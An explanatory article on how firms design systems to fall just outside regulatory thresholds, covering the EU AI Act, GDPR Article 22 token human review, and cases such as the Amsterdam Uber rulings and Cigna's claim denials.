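# Designing AI systems to fall just outside regulatory thresholds

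## Regulatory thresholds and the incentive to stay outside them

A regulatory threshold is the point, set by a number or a description, at which legal duties under a rule begin. A French company takes on a set of labour-law duties when it reaches 50 employees. Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model takes on extra duties once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Duties are lighter or absent outside the threshold, so some firms will try to stay there. Threshold gaming means arranging a system to fall outside a threshold without a matching reduction in the risk that the rule targets.

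Lawmakers have decent reasons for using thresholds. Duties cost money, and imposing all of them on every small program would burden many harmless ones. A threshold also tells people in advance whether the duties apply to them, and it spares the authority from assessing each case from scratch, which it often could not do anyway. Tax law has long worked this way. *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and Administration* (Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 1999) points out that practical concerns shape much of the income tax. If governments tax capital gains at all, they do so when the owner sells, largely because that is easier to administer than taxing each year's rise in value. The danger of an AI model is also hard to measure directly, but the operations used to train it can be counted, at least roughly.

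Regulatory thresholds for AI differ in what it takes to stay outside them. Some are based on numbers, such as training computation, chip speed or a company's annual revenue, and changing the number usually takes engineering work or a different way of counting. Others depend on human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a company might change its legal position by changing its staffing. Many rules depend on what a system is used for. The AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, and its list of high-risk areas includes education. Sometimes the regulated company determines the category itself. The provider, which is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, states the system's purpose and in some cases also judges whether it is high-risk,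 so staying outside the category may take only a few paragraphs in a technical document.

### What a step in cost does

Take a duty that costs €400,000 to meet and applies in full the moment a system crosses the line. The figure is not outlandish. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that bringing some systems into compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as that, and that the Act could add up to 17% to development costs. Now suppose several firms have systems a little past the line. One can redesign its system for €50,000 and comes out €350,000 ahead. Another needs €250,000 and still gains €150,000. A firm that would have to spend €600,000 complies instead. Every firm that can get below the line for less than €400,000 gains by doing so, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not the redesign makes anyone safer. (If duties rose in small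 steps, slipping under any one step would save much less.)

The AI Act's fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue make breaking the rules risky, but they do not remove the incentive to stay outside a threshold, because a firm outside it has broken no rules. Yew and colleagues argue that costly duties and heavy penalties together push firms to follow the letter of the law while avoiding as much of its substance as they can.

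The firms that can get under most cheaply are usually those already close to the line. So if a threshold has this effect, it ought to show up in data as an unusual number of firms or products sitting just below it, with a gap just above. Economists call the pattern bunching. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, model it for firms facing a limit of N employees. A manager of ability α who hires n workers at wage w produces αf(n), with each extra worker adding a little less than the one before. Up to N workers, profit is

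αf(n) − wn.

Past N the firm bears a fixed cost F and an extra cost per worker that acts like a tax, so profit becomes

αf(n) − τwn − F, with τ greater than 1.

Managers of modest ability never wanted more than N workers. The most able go well past N and pay. In between are managers who would have grown and instead stop at exactly N. The top of that group is the manager, of ability α_r, who does equally well either way:

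α_r f(N) − wN = α_r f(n_r) − τw n_r − F.

Here n_r is the smallest size that any firm past the line chooses, and no firm picks a size between N and n_r.

That gap can be surprisingly wide. In the paper's numerical illustration, the limit is 49 workers, and the duties add 1% to labour costs plus a one-off charge of 7% of a single worker's wage. That is enough to leave no firms between 49 and 60 workers, because a firm close to its best size loses very little by moving a few workers away from it. With the same numbers and a fixed wage, a firm that would have had 55 employees loses about 0.17 of one worker's wage by stopping at 49, against about 0.62 if it grows past the limit and pays for the duties. A modest duty can therefore keep firms at the limit even if they would otherwise have been some distance above it, provided that they can reduce what the rule counts without much loss.

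### French firms at 50 employees

The French threshold is probably the best-studied case, though the data fit the model imperfectly. At 50 employees a firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In tax data for 2000, manufacturing firms cluster at about 46 to 49 employees, and their number falls sharply at 50. The United States has no comparable cluster at that size. From the shape of the French distribution, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

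Much of the pile-up of French firms at 49 employees may come from under-reporting. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) noted that employers fill in the headcount in the tax data themselves, that it has no direct effect on their tax bill, and that inspectors have little reason to check it. They rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, where errors carry heavy fines, using the same definition as the tax form. The spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms that under-reported rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Under-reporting by one worker jumped among firms with 50 employees, under-reporting by two among firms with 51, and so on. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% as declared size passed 49, but there was practically no jump where real size passed 50.

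Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, dispute this. Payroll data have their own faults, they reply: up to 18% of the hours figures are imputed, and agency workers, who matter for the legal count, are missing before 2018. Errors like these could blur a real spike. The point about hours is fair against a count of full-time equivalents, but Askenazy and colleagues also found no spike in a plain headcount, which does not need hours at all. (The two sides do not even agree on what year-end headcounts from the payroll data look like. Garicano and colleagues saw a jump at 50, though a less clear one than in the tax data; Askenazy and colleagues report none.)

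There is also some evidence that firms change their actual behaviour. Aghion and colleagues found a sharp fall in the share of innovating firms just below the threshold, which is consistent with firms there no longer trying to grow. This is not conclusive, since the firms that under-report also perform worse economically, and had done so for years beforehand. Perhaps stronger evidence is that firms approaching 50 employees invest more in capital and lengthen their employees' hours, so that they can expand without hiring. Declared size undisputedly bunches at 49, but how much real size does is still open. The numbers do not seem sufficient to separate firms that stopped hiring, firms that grew by other means and firms that under-reported their size.

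### Proxies under pressure

Headcount is a proxy, something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of what its writers care about. Training computation is a proxy for how dangerous a model might be, and the presence of a human is a proxy for how carefully someone considered a decision. Proxies tend to work well until people have a reason to influence them. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about central banks in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks in several countries adopted monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the measure's relationship with inflation then broke down. The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

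*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. A proxy may match its target imperfectly from the start, or it may stop matching at extreme values. The other two mechanisms, called causal and adversarial, affect thresholds more. In the causal case, the proxy is correlated with the risk but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy leaves the risk unchanged. In the adversarial case, someone whose aims differ from the rule-maker's looks for a way to change the proxy without changing the risk.

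How badly this goes depends on the gap between the proxy and the real thing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the true goal G as the measure M plus a discrepancy ξ:

G = M + ξ.

They then ask what happens to the goal G as someone pushes the measure M ever higher. When very large discrepancies between the two are not rare enough, pushing M higher stops helping G or actively harms it. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which uses the same notation, includes a case in which M stays informative however high it is pushed, and G rises with it.

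The same notation applies to thresholds if G is the risk, M is the quantity the threshold measures, and ξ is the part of the risk that M does not capture. When a firm lowers M to get under the threshold, the risk falls by the same amount if ξ stays constant, but does not change if ξ rises by as much as M fell.

An arrangement just outside a threshold should be judged by whether the risk fell along with the measured quantity. If it did, the threshold worked as intended and the firm did not game it, even if the firm acted purely to escape the duty. A developer who stays under a compute limit by training a smaller and less capable model has done roughly what the limit was for, but one who stays under it with a model as dangerous as one above it has not. An authority able to measure the risk directly would have little need for the proxy, so regulators usually have to judge by indirect signs,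 such as whether the product still does the same job for the same customers.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tax scholars have long classified this kind of conduct. Slemrod and Yitzhaki define evasion by its illegality. The French employer who has 53 people on the payroll but reports 49 comes at least close to evasion if the firm then uses the false figure to skip its duties. Slemrod and Yitzhaki divide lawful responses into real responses and avoidance. A real response is a change in what the taxpayer does because the tax has changed relative prices. Avoidance means paying less while doing much the same as before, for instance by renaming a consumer loan as a home equity loan or by shifting a sale into another tax year. Asking whether the risk fell is a version of this distinction, with risk in place of consumption.

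Deliberately going close to a legal line is not in itself wrongful. In Superior Oil v. Mississippi (1930), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that the very meaning of a line in the law is that "you intentionally may go as close to it as you can" without passing it. Some legal systems qualify this with general anti-avoidance rules. The word "avoidance" is not always neutral, though. Nussim (2019), in the *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, notes that the academic literature has no clear definition of it and describes it as generally covering illegitimate reactions that thwart a rule's effect.

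"Avoision" fills the space between the two terms. It means conduct that keeps to the letter of a law and defeats its purpose. The word is at least as old as Ilersic's *Tax avoision* (1979), a collection of essays from the Institute of Economic Affairs in London. Yew and colleagues brought it to the AI Act, and they count conduct as avoision only if it meets three criteria:

1. It complies with the letter of the Act.
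2. It runs against the Act's intent in one way or another.
3. It makes economic sense, for example because it costs less than compliance.

The economic criterion is the €400,000 calculation again. The intent criterion is harder to define, because the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but also to promote innovation and keep the market open to small companies. Yew and colleagues' category of avoision is therefore wider than threshold gaming. It includes some conduct because it harms competition, even when the danger to the public is unchanged or irrelevant.

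They sort the conduct into three tiers, according to how much of the Act still applies to the firm. In the *scope* tier, the firm escapes the law altogether. Their precedent is European seed producers, who responded to limits on genetically modified crops by using radiation and mutagenic chemicals to breed crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as modified. The risk does not seem to have fallen much. According to *Dan Burk on perverse innovation* (2016), a summary of a law article by Burk, most scientists would call such crops genetically modified and might even find them more worrying. An AI company could try something similar by wrapping a model in ordinary rule-based software, which the Act's definition of an AI system leaves out. It could also run the model abroad and have a person there pass on decisions based on its output. The drafters partly foresaw this second move,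 and a recital extends the Act to foreign companies whose output is intended for use in the EU.

The *exemptions* tier covers firms that stay within the law's scope but claim one of its exceptions. For example, Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. The AI Act also has exemptions for research and for open-source systems. A company could call a system open while withholding its documentation or restricting access to it. The benefit is limited, since the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems.

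In the *categories* tier, a firm accepts that the law applies but aims for a category with lighter requirements. Chrysler designed the PT Cruiser, a small car from 2001, with wheels spaced so that US environmental rules treated it as a light truck, which faces easier requirements than a passenger car. The regulatory reward for such designs is real but easy to overestimate. Resources' *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production of Larger Vehicles* puts the incentives to enlarge a vehicle and to convert a car into a light truck at several thousand dollars each. But buyers will pay about $8,900 extra for all-wheel drive, around three times what the maker gains in credits from reclassifying, so customer demand also favored light trucks. US regulators have since moved to close the loophole, according to The Autopian's *How NHTSA Killing The 'Light-Truck'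 Loophole Could Have Strange Outcomes*. For the AI Act, Yew and colleagues imagine a company presenting a classroom tool as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, because general-purpose models carry fewer duties than high-risk education systems.

Most of these strategies are hypothetical. Yew and colleagues report finding little documentation of avoision of the Act so far, and they argue largely from precedent in other fields. The Act was new and no court had interpreted it, so they accept that rulings could make some of the strategies implausible. Precedent also includes attempts that eventually failed, such as two of Burk's examples: Grokster, a file-sharing service, and Aereo, which built an elaborate system of antennae to fit through a gap in copyright law.

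Yew and colleagues also concede that exploitable loopholes can produce socially useful innovation. Burk goes further and suggests that regulators might design some loopholes on purpose, to steer firms towards worthwhile inventions. For that to work, innovating would have to cost a firm less than literal compliance, lobbying or breaking the rule. Burk admits that such loopholes would not be easy to design.

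## Token human review and the European rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated, so a company can try to escape it by having an employee review the program's output before it takes effect. This probably reduces the risk to the person affected if the employee weighs each case and sometimes decides differently from the program. Approving whatever appears on the screen is token human review, and it leaves that person no safer than no review at all.

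### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work.

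The rule restricts a decision about a person only if it has a serious effect, such as refusing a loan, and no human has a real part in it. Choosing which advert to show usually doesn't have a serious effect. In *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office accepts that tailoring marketing to a customer's profile is a decision about the customer, but says the rule restricts it only if the effect is significant and no human is involved.

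A firm can contest any of these elements. It might argue that the effect is too small to matter, or that it only calculates a score and somebody else decides, which was the issue in the SCHUFA case before the EU's Court of Justice. But of these elements, a firm has the most direct control over human involvement, since it can assign someone to the task.

Solely automated decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A firm relying on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Other articles of the GDPR require firms to tell people that they make solely automated decisions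 and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

There is a long-running argument about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or only a right to object. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition, according to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*. Under the UK's older Data Protection Act 1998, by contrast, people had to send the company a written notice asking it not to decide automatically, as Allen & Overy note. The distinction matters for gaming because if the rule applied only when somebody objected, most firms would receive few objections and would hardly need a reviewer. Under a prohibition, every significant automated decision that no exception covers is a breach, and the fine can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

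### What a reviewer saves the firm

Once a person counts as involved in a decision, the firm needs none of the three exceptions, does not have to offer human review under Article 22, and does not have the specific duty to explain the logic. The rest of the GDPR still applies, including the need for a lawful basis and people's right to see their own data.

Suppose that a firm makes 100,000 significant decisions a year and pays reviewers €30 an hour. Careful review at 15 minutes a case costs €750,000, while token review at ten seconds a case costs about €8,300. If the firm instead automates openly under one of the exceptions, and 2% of people request a human review that takes half an hour, the staff time costs €30,000, plus the cost of writing the notices and explaining the system. Reviewing every case properly is by far the most expensive option, and token review is the cheapest unless someone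 examines it closely. These figures are invented, but the ranking probably holds for most decisions made in bulk.

A firm that can use an exception therefore gains only modestly from token review. The temptation is much greater where no exception fits, because the firm must then pay for real review or stop automating to comply with the law. Besides saving staff time, token review may let a firm avoid explaining its pricing or fraud detection. Those explanations could help competitors, fraudsters and workers who want to challenge their pay.

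### How regulators test the reviewer's part

The main European guidance is WP251, which the Article 29 Working Party, a body of the EU's national data protection authorities, published in draft in 2017 and revised in 2018. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed it. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* summarizes the guidance as saying that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The standard example is employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the review must also include a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has supplied.

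A clerk who needs a manager's permission to depart from a score would seem to lack the authority. An employee who does not know what the score measures lacks the competence, and one who sees only a name and a number cannot consider the relevant data. A reviewer could formally meet all three requirements and still apply the output routinely, which WP251 also treats as solely automated. If the reviewer takes account of other factors before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

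Some of these criteria are easier to fake than others. A firm can document authority with a job description and competence with a training certificate, and both cost about as little as the token reviewer. Routine approval is visible only in what reviewers do over many cases, and WP251 sets no minimum time per case or share of reversals. A minimum would be hard to set because reviewers who reverse 0.1% of outputs may be inattentive, or the system may be very good. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about how people treat automated recommendations.

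The ICO's guidance on the original Article 22 applies much the same test, which is whether a human reviews the decision before it takes effect and has discretion to alter it. In one of its two workplace examples, a system monitors a factory worker's productivity and sets the worker's pay from the data, so the decision is solely automated. In the other, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, but the decision is not solely automated because a human resources manager reviews the record and decides to issue a warning. This holds only if the manager actually reviews the record, and a manager who signed every warning the system produced without doing so would leave the same paper trail.

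### The Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

In three rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge whether such a paper trail reflected real human review. Drivers for Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola, most of them working in the UK, had sued in Amsterdam, where the companies had Dutch entities. In the first case, Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, on suspicion of fraud. In the second, six UK drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them to rides, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. In the third, drivers asked Ola about ride allocation, an "earning profile" and a "fraud probability score", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that case.

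These disputes were largely about what information companies had to disclose. A company had to explain the logic behind a solely automated decision, but could withhold much more if a person had made the decision.

In 2021, the district court had found that Ola subjected drivers to automated decisions, including wage penalties. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier ruling that workers were subject to automated decision-making under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). But the court accepted Uber's defence of its account closures. Uber said that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialist Risk team then investigated, and that at least two employees had to agree before the company closed an account.

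On appeal, the judges wanted evidence that this procedure had made a difference, and they were not persuaded that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualified these employees to judge the cases, and nobody had heard the drivers before their accounts were closed. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the deactivation case, the procedure allowed for a warning and a temporary block before a final decision, but there were no examples or figures for cases in which the Risk team had then contacted a driver and based its decision on the conversation. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, treats the ruling as a source of detail on what genuine human involvement must include.

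Requiring a second employee to agree does little to meet these points, because the second review adds nothing if both employees confirm whatever the software flagged. Files showing what the reviewers looked at might have helped Uber, as might cases in which they cleared a driver the software had flagged.

A press report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces lists the decisions that the court counted as automated:

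- assigning rides
- calculating prices
- rating drivers
- calculating fraud probability scores
- deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

It is not surprising that these decisions passed the test of significant effect, even though several look minor individually. A single ride is worth little, but the system that assigns rides strongly influences what a driver earns.

Accounts of the last item conflict. According to WageIndicator's summary of the deactivation case, the court concluded that every closure involved meaningful human intervention. That was the district court's view in 2021, and the summary may have taken it from there. Later events fit the press report better. In October 2023 a court held that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated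 data protection rights* (2023). Eurofound describes that case as being about the automated dismissal of two drivers, from Portugal and the UK. Four drivers had sued, so the finding may not have covered all of them.

The appeal court also refused to let the companies use trade secrecy to withhold information relevant to explaining the decisions. As a result of the finding, Uber lost the secrecy that human review would have protected. But the €584,000 was a penalty for failing to hand over information after losing, not a fine for presenting token review as real, and it is a small sum for a company of Uber's size. The drivers also needed specialist lawyers, a union and several years of litigation to find out how little the company could show about its reviewers. Most people who lose an account or a loan don't have these resources, and a firm considering token review can factor that into its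 decision.

### Does a strict test penalise useful automation?

While WP251 was still a draft, the European Banking Federation objected in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) that human decisions are often biased and that automation can make decisions fairer and more accurate. It wanted regulators to treat Article 22 as a right that people could invoke rather than as a full prohibition. The objection has some merit. If a model judges credit applications better than a loan officer does, an officer with real power to overrule it could make the decisions worse as well as slower.

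Article 22 does not force the bank to employ a token reviewer. The bank can let the model decide, rely on contract or explicit consent, and have a human review the result for customers who contest it. Token review would also be a strange way to defend good automation, because it leaves the model's decision unchanged and takes away the customer's right to challenge it, which is the main way of catching the model's mistakes.

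The strength of this reply depends on how much the exceptions allow. Bird & Bird report that the Working Party thought "necessary" for a contract should be read narrowly, and a firm whose staff could have made the decision may struggle to argue that automation was necessary. Explicit consent must be freely given, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The third exception requires legislation. An online lender can probably qualify for an exception, but an employer or a ride-hailing company may well not. That seems to me a reason to widen the exceptions rather than tolerate token review.

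 The UK and the European Commission have both since moved in that direction.

### The United Kingdom's 2025 reform

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated when no human played a meaningful part in making it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This test is close to the one in WP251, but because it is now in statute, a firm cannot dismiss it as a regulator's opinion.

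The larger change is that UK firms can now openly automate most significant decisions in full without needing one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

This makes token review less rewarding for most firms. In the earlier example, a firm without an exception was choosing between token review for €8,300 and careful review for €750,000. It can now automate openly for about €30,000 plus the cost of notices and explanations, so token review saves it perhaps €22,000 plus those extra costs, and carries a legal risk. For decisions based on sensitive data, firms still have the same incentive to use token review as before, and the statutory definition matters more.

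Some of the people affected lose protection, because a prohibition covers even those who never complain, whereas the new safeguards mostly help those who know about them and use them. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could use that power to rule out common forms of token review, or to accept weak review as meaningful.

### The Commission's proposal and its status in late 2026

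In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Commission's wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), drops the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" where one of the same three conditions holds. The contract condition would apply even if the firm could have reached the decision another way, so a lender could automate a decision that its staff were able to make.

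EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The number of exceptions would stay the same, but the contract exception would become considerably easier to use. A firm would then gain less from token review where there is a contract, for the same reason as in the UK. Little would change in other cases, because the proposal does not change the word "solely" or the test of the reviewer.

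In the Council, the member states have pulled back from the new wording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early Council compromise appeared to remove the change to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, returns to the "right not to be subject" and restates the exceptions and safeguards. Its recital still appears to include the Commission's point that a firm may automate a decision that a human could also have made. If that point stays in the final text, the contract exception would widen even though the article kept its traditional form.

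None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks between the institutions have to wait for the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expected Parliament's position in February. That date may slip. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December that divisions within the EPP, Parliament's largest group, had paused its negotiations.

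The Commission's proposed package would also let firms refuse an access request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The Amsterdam drivers were using data protection law in what was partly a labour dispute, and a company could try to describe their requests as this kind of abuse. The Council's drafts are narrower and require the firm to show abusive intent. A wider contract exception would reduce what a firm gains from token review, but weaker access rights would also make it less likely to be caught, and it is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

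## What human reviewers do with automated recommendations

Several measures can help to tell real review from token review, but most of them are easy to misread.

### Measuring a reviewer

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect. Two seconds is too short for anyone to review a ten-page file, but a longer time doesn't prove that real review took place, because a reviewer could spend ten minutes looking for reasons to agree with the software.

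The next measure is the share of outputs that reviewers change. Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and reviewers change 0.1% of its outputs. In 100,000 decisions there are 5,000 errors and 100 changes. Even if every change corrects an error, 4,900 errors remain, so the reviewers have caught at most one in fifty. In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share that reviewers change, and p the share of those changes that correct an error, then

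share of errors corrected = c × p / e.

The share of changes that correct an error matters as much as the number of changes. If reviewers make 100 changes, and 50 correct an error while the other 50 turn a right decision into a wrong one, the total number of errors stays the same.

A low rate of changes proves nothing by itself, however, since the system may be accurate. Testing this requires an estimate of the error rate, e, that does not come from the reviewers. Experienced staff could decide a random sample of 400 cases without seeing the system's output. If the true error rate is 5%, the estimate from this sample will usually fall between about 3% and 7%, which is enough to show that a 0.1% rate of changes is far too low. This method works less well where careful people disagree about the right answer, as they often do about whether an applicant "fits" a job.

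A firm can also insert some outputs it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as it removes the rest before they affect anyone. It can also record each reviewer's own view before showing the output. If reviewers who would have approved a loan routinely switch to refusal once they see the score, the score is determining the outcome. This last measure is probably the most informative, but it requires reviewers to work through the whole case, which is the work the firm wanted to save.

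### Cigna's doctors

Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Unlike the Article 22 threshold, this rule applies whatever software the insurer uses, but token review saves money in much the same way. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the insurer Cigna handled some of these reviews. Its PxDx system compared the billed procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, and former employees said that doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. Internal records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

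That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna's target for deciding a prior authorization request was four minutes, according to a later ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a US physicians' group. At that pace, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues complaining that four minutes was too short to do a good job.

Real review would also have removed the financial reason for denying these claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, which is less than an ordinary denial could cost. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

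Cigna (2023) replied that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that its denials were under 1% of all claims. The company said the process denied nobody care because it took place after treatment. It also said the software automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company said the rest went to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

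The 94% figure covers what the software did before any doctor was involved. Judging the doctors' review would require the share of mismatched claims they decided to pay, which neither side has published. Cigna's better argument is that comparing codes with a published policy is simple and leaves little for a doctor to add. That may be true of many claims, but the software can apply the policy perfectly and still be wrong about the patient. Cigna refused to pay for one man's $350 vitamin D test, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no documented deficiency, even though the test itself had found one. An outside reviewer eventually ruled that the test was necessary.

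Successful appeals also suggest that some denials were wrong. The chair of a House committee wrote to Cigna about the high rate at which PxDx appeals succeeded, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that rate can't be used as the error rate for people who paid without appealing.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go forward because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate medical need (Courthouse News). Three of the six plaintiffs could not bring those claims because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produced a particular letter and that these three had none (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*,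 2025). The three suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system, but they had no evidence. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm." By August 2026, it had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). The court has set trial for November 2027, so it is still undecided whether 1.2 seconds can count as a doctor's review.

### Polish job centres

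From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. About a third were placed in the lowest profile, which shut them out of most forms of help. A counsellor interviewed each person, entered the answers, and could change the profile the program proposed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so they evidently knew they could. The same researchers' later work gives a less precise figure, below 4%.

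The effort and scrutiny involved in changing a profile are a more likely explanation for this than satisfaction with the tool. In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called it useless in their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Counsellors could accept a profile with no extra work, but they had to justify any change in writing, and the software warned them that it recorded every change. They also had little time. Each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014, and interviews that December averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in.

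If the program had misclassified 5% of people, changing 0.58% of profiles could have corrected at most about 12% of the errors. But nobody knows the error rate, and it is not clear what would have counted as an error, because the ministry had tuned the formula to put preset shares of people into each profile rather than to estimate anyone's chances of finding work.

Counsellors also influenced results in ways that the share of changed outputs does not measure. The questionnaire had no answer for homelessness, for example, so one counsellor might tick "too much competition" and another "health restrictions", and some made sure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes such practices as working around the system without openly correcting it. They did not always benefit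 the person being scored, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

There is no sign that Poland added the counsellors to escape a legal duty. The case matters because an organisation can produce near-automatic approval through caseloads and paperwork alone, without ordering it. *How Context Matters*, a more recent study of the same system, likewise argues that research has concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected factors such as policy, organisation, professional norms and technology.

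### British recruiters who thought they were deciding

The ICO found a similar problem among British employers. For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), it contacted 37 employers that it thought were probably using automated recruitment tools. Most thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, since a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. After meetings, correspondence and some demonstrations, the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were likely to be making solely automated decisions. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

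The figure of 16 out of 37 can't be generalized to all British employers, because the ICO picked firms where it expected to find automation, the firms took part voluntarily, and the ICO did not audit them. Employers with something to hide would probably have shown the ICO less.

Human review can be real for some applicants and token for others in the same hiring round. In the ICO's case study on meaningful human involvement, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but in practice studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager carries them out.

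Averages can hide uneven review. Suppose a manager spends 20 minutes on each of 50 candidates the tool marked green and two seconds on each of 800 it marked red. The average is about 72 seconds per candidate, which might look reasonable for a first sift, but 94% of the candidates got two seconds. The manager could also reject half of the green candidates, producing a high share of changed outputs without correcting any wrong red ratings. An authority would need separate figures for rejected candidates, who have the most reason to want a review.

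Few of these employers seem to have planned to get around the rule, but the applicants who got the two-second glance were no better protected as a result. The employers thought the tools were only supporting their decisions, and many tool providers had not designed or marketed them to do more.

### Experiments on deference

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, count it among the main limits on meaningful human intervention. Experiments can measure it more directly than field data can, because the researchers decide which recommendations are wrong.

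In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so experience helped, but not nearly enough to make them a dependable check.

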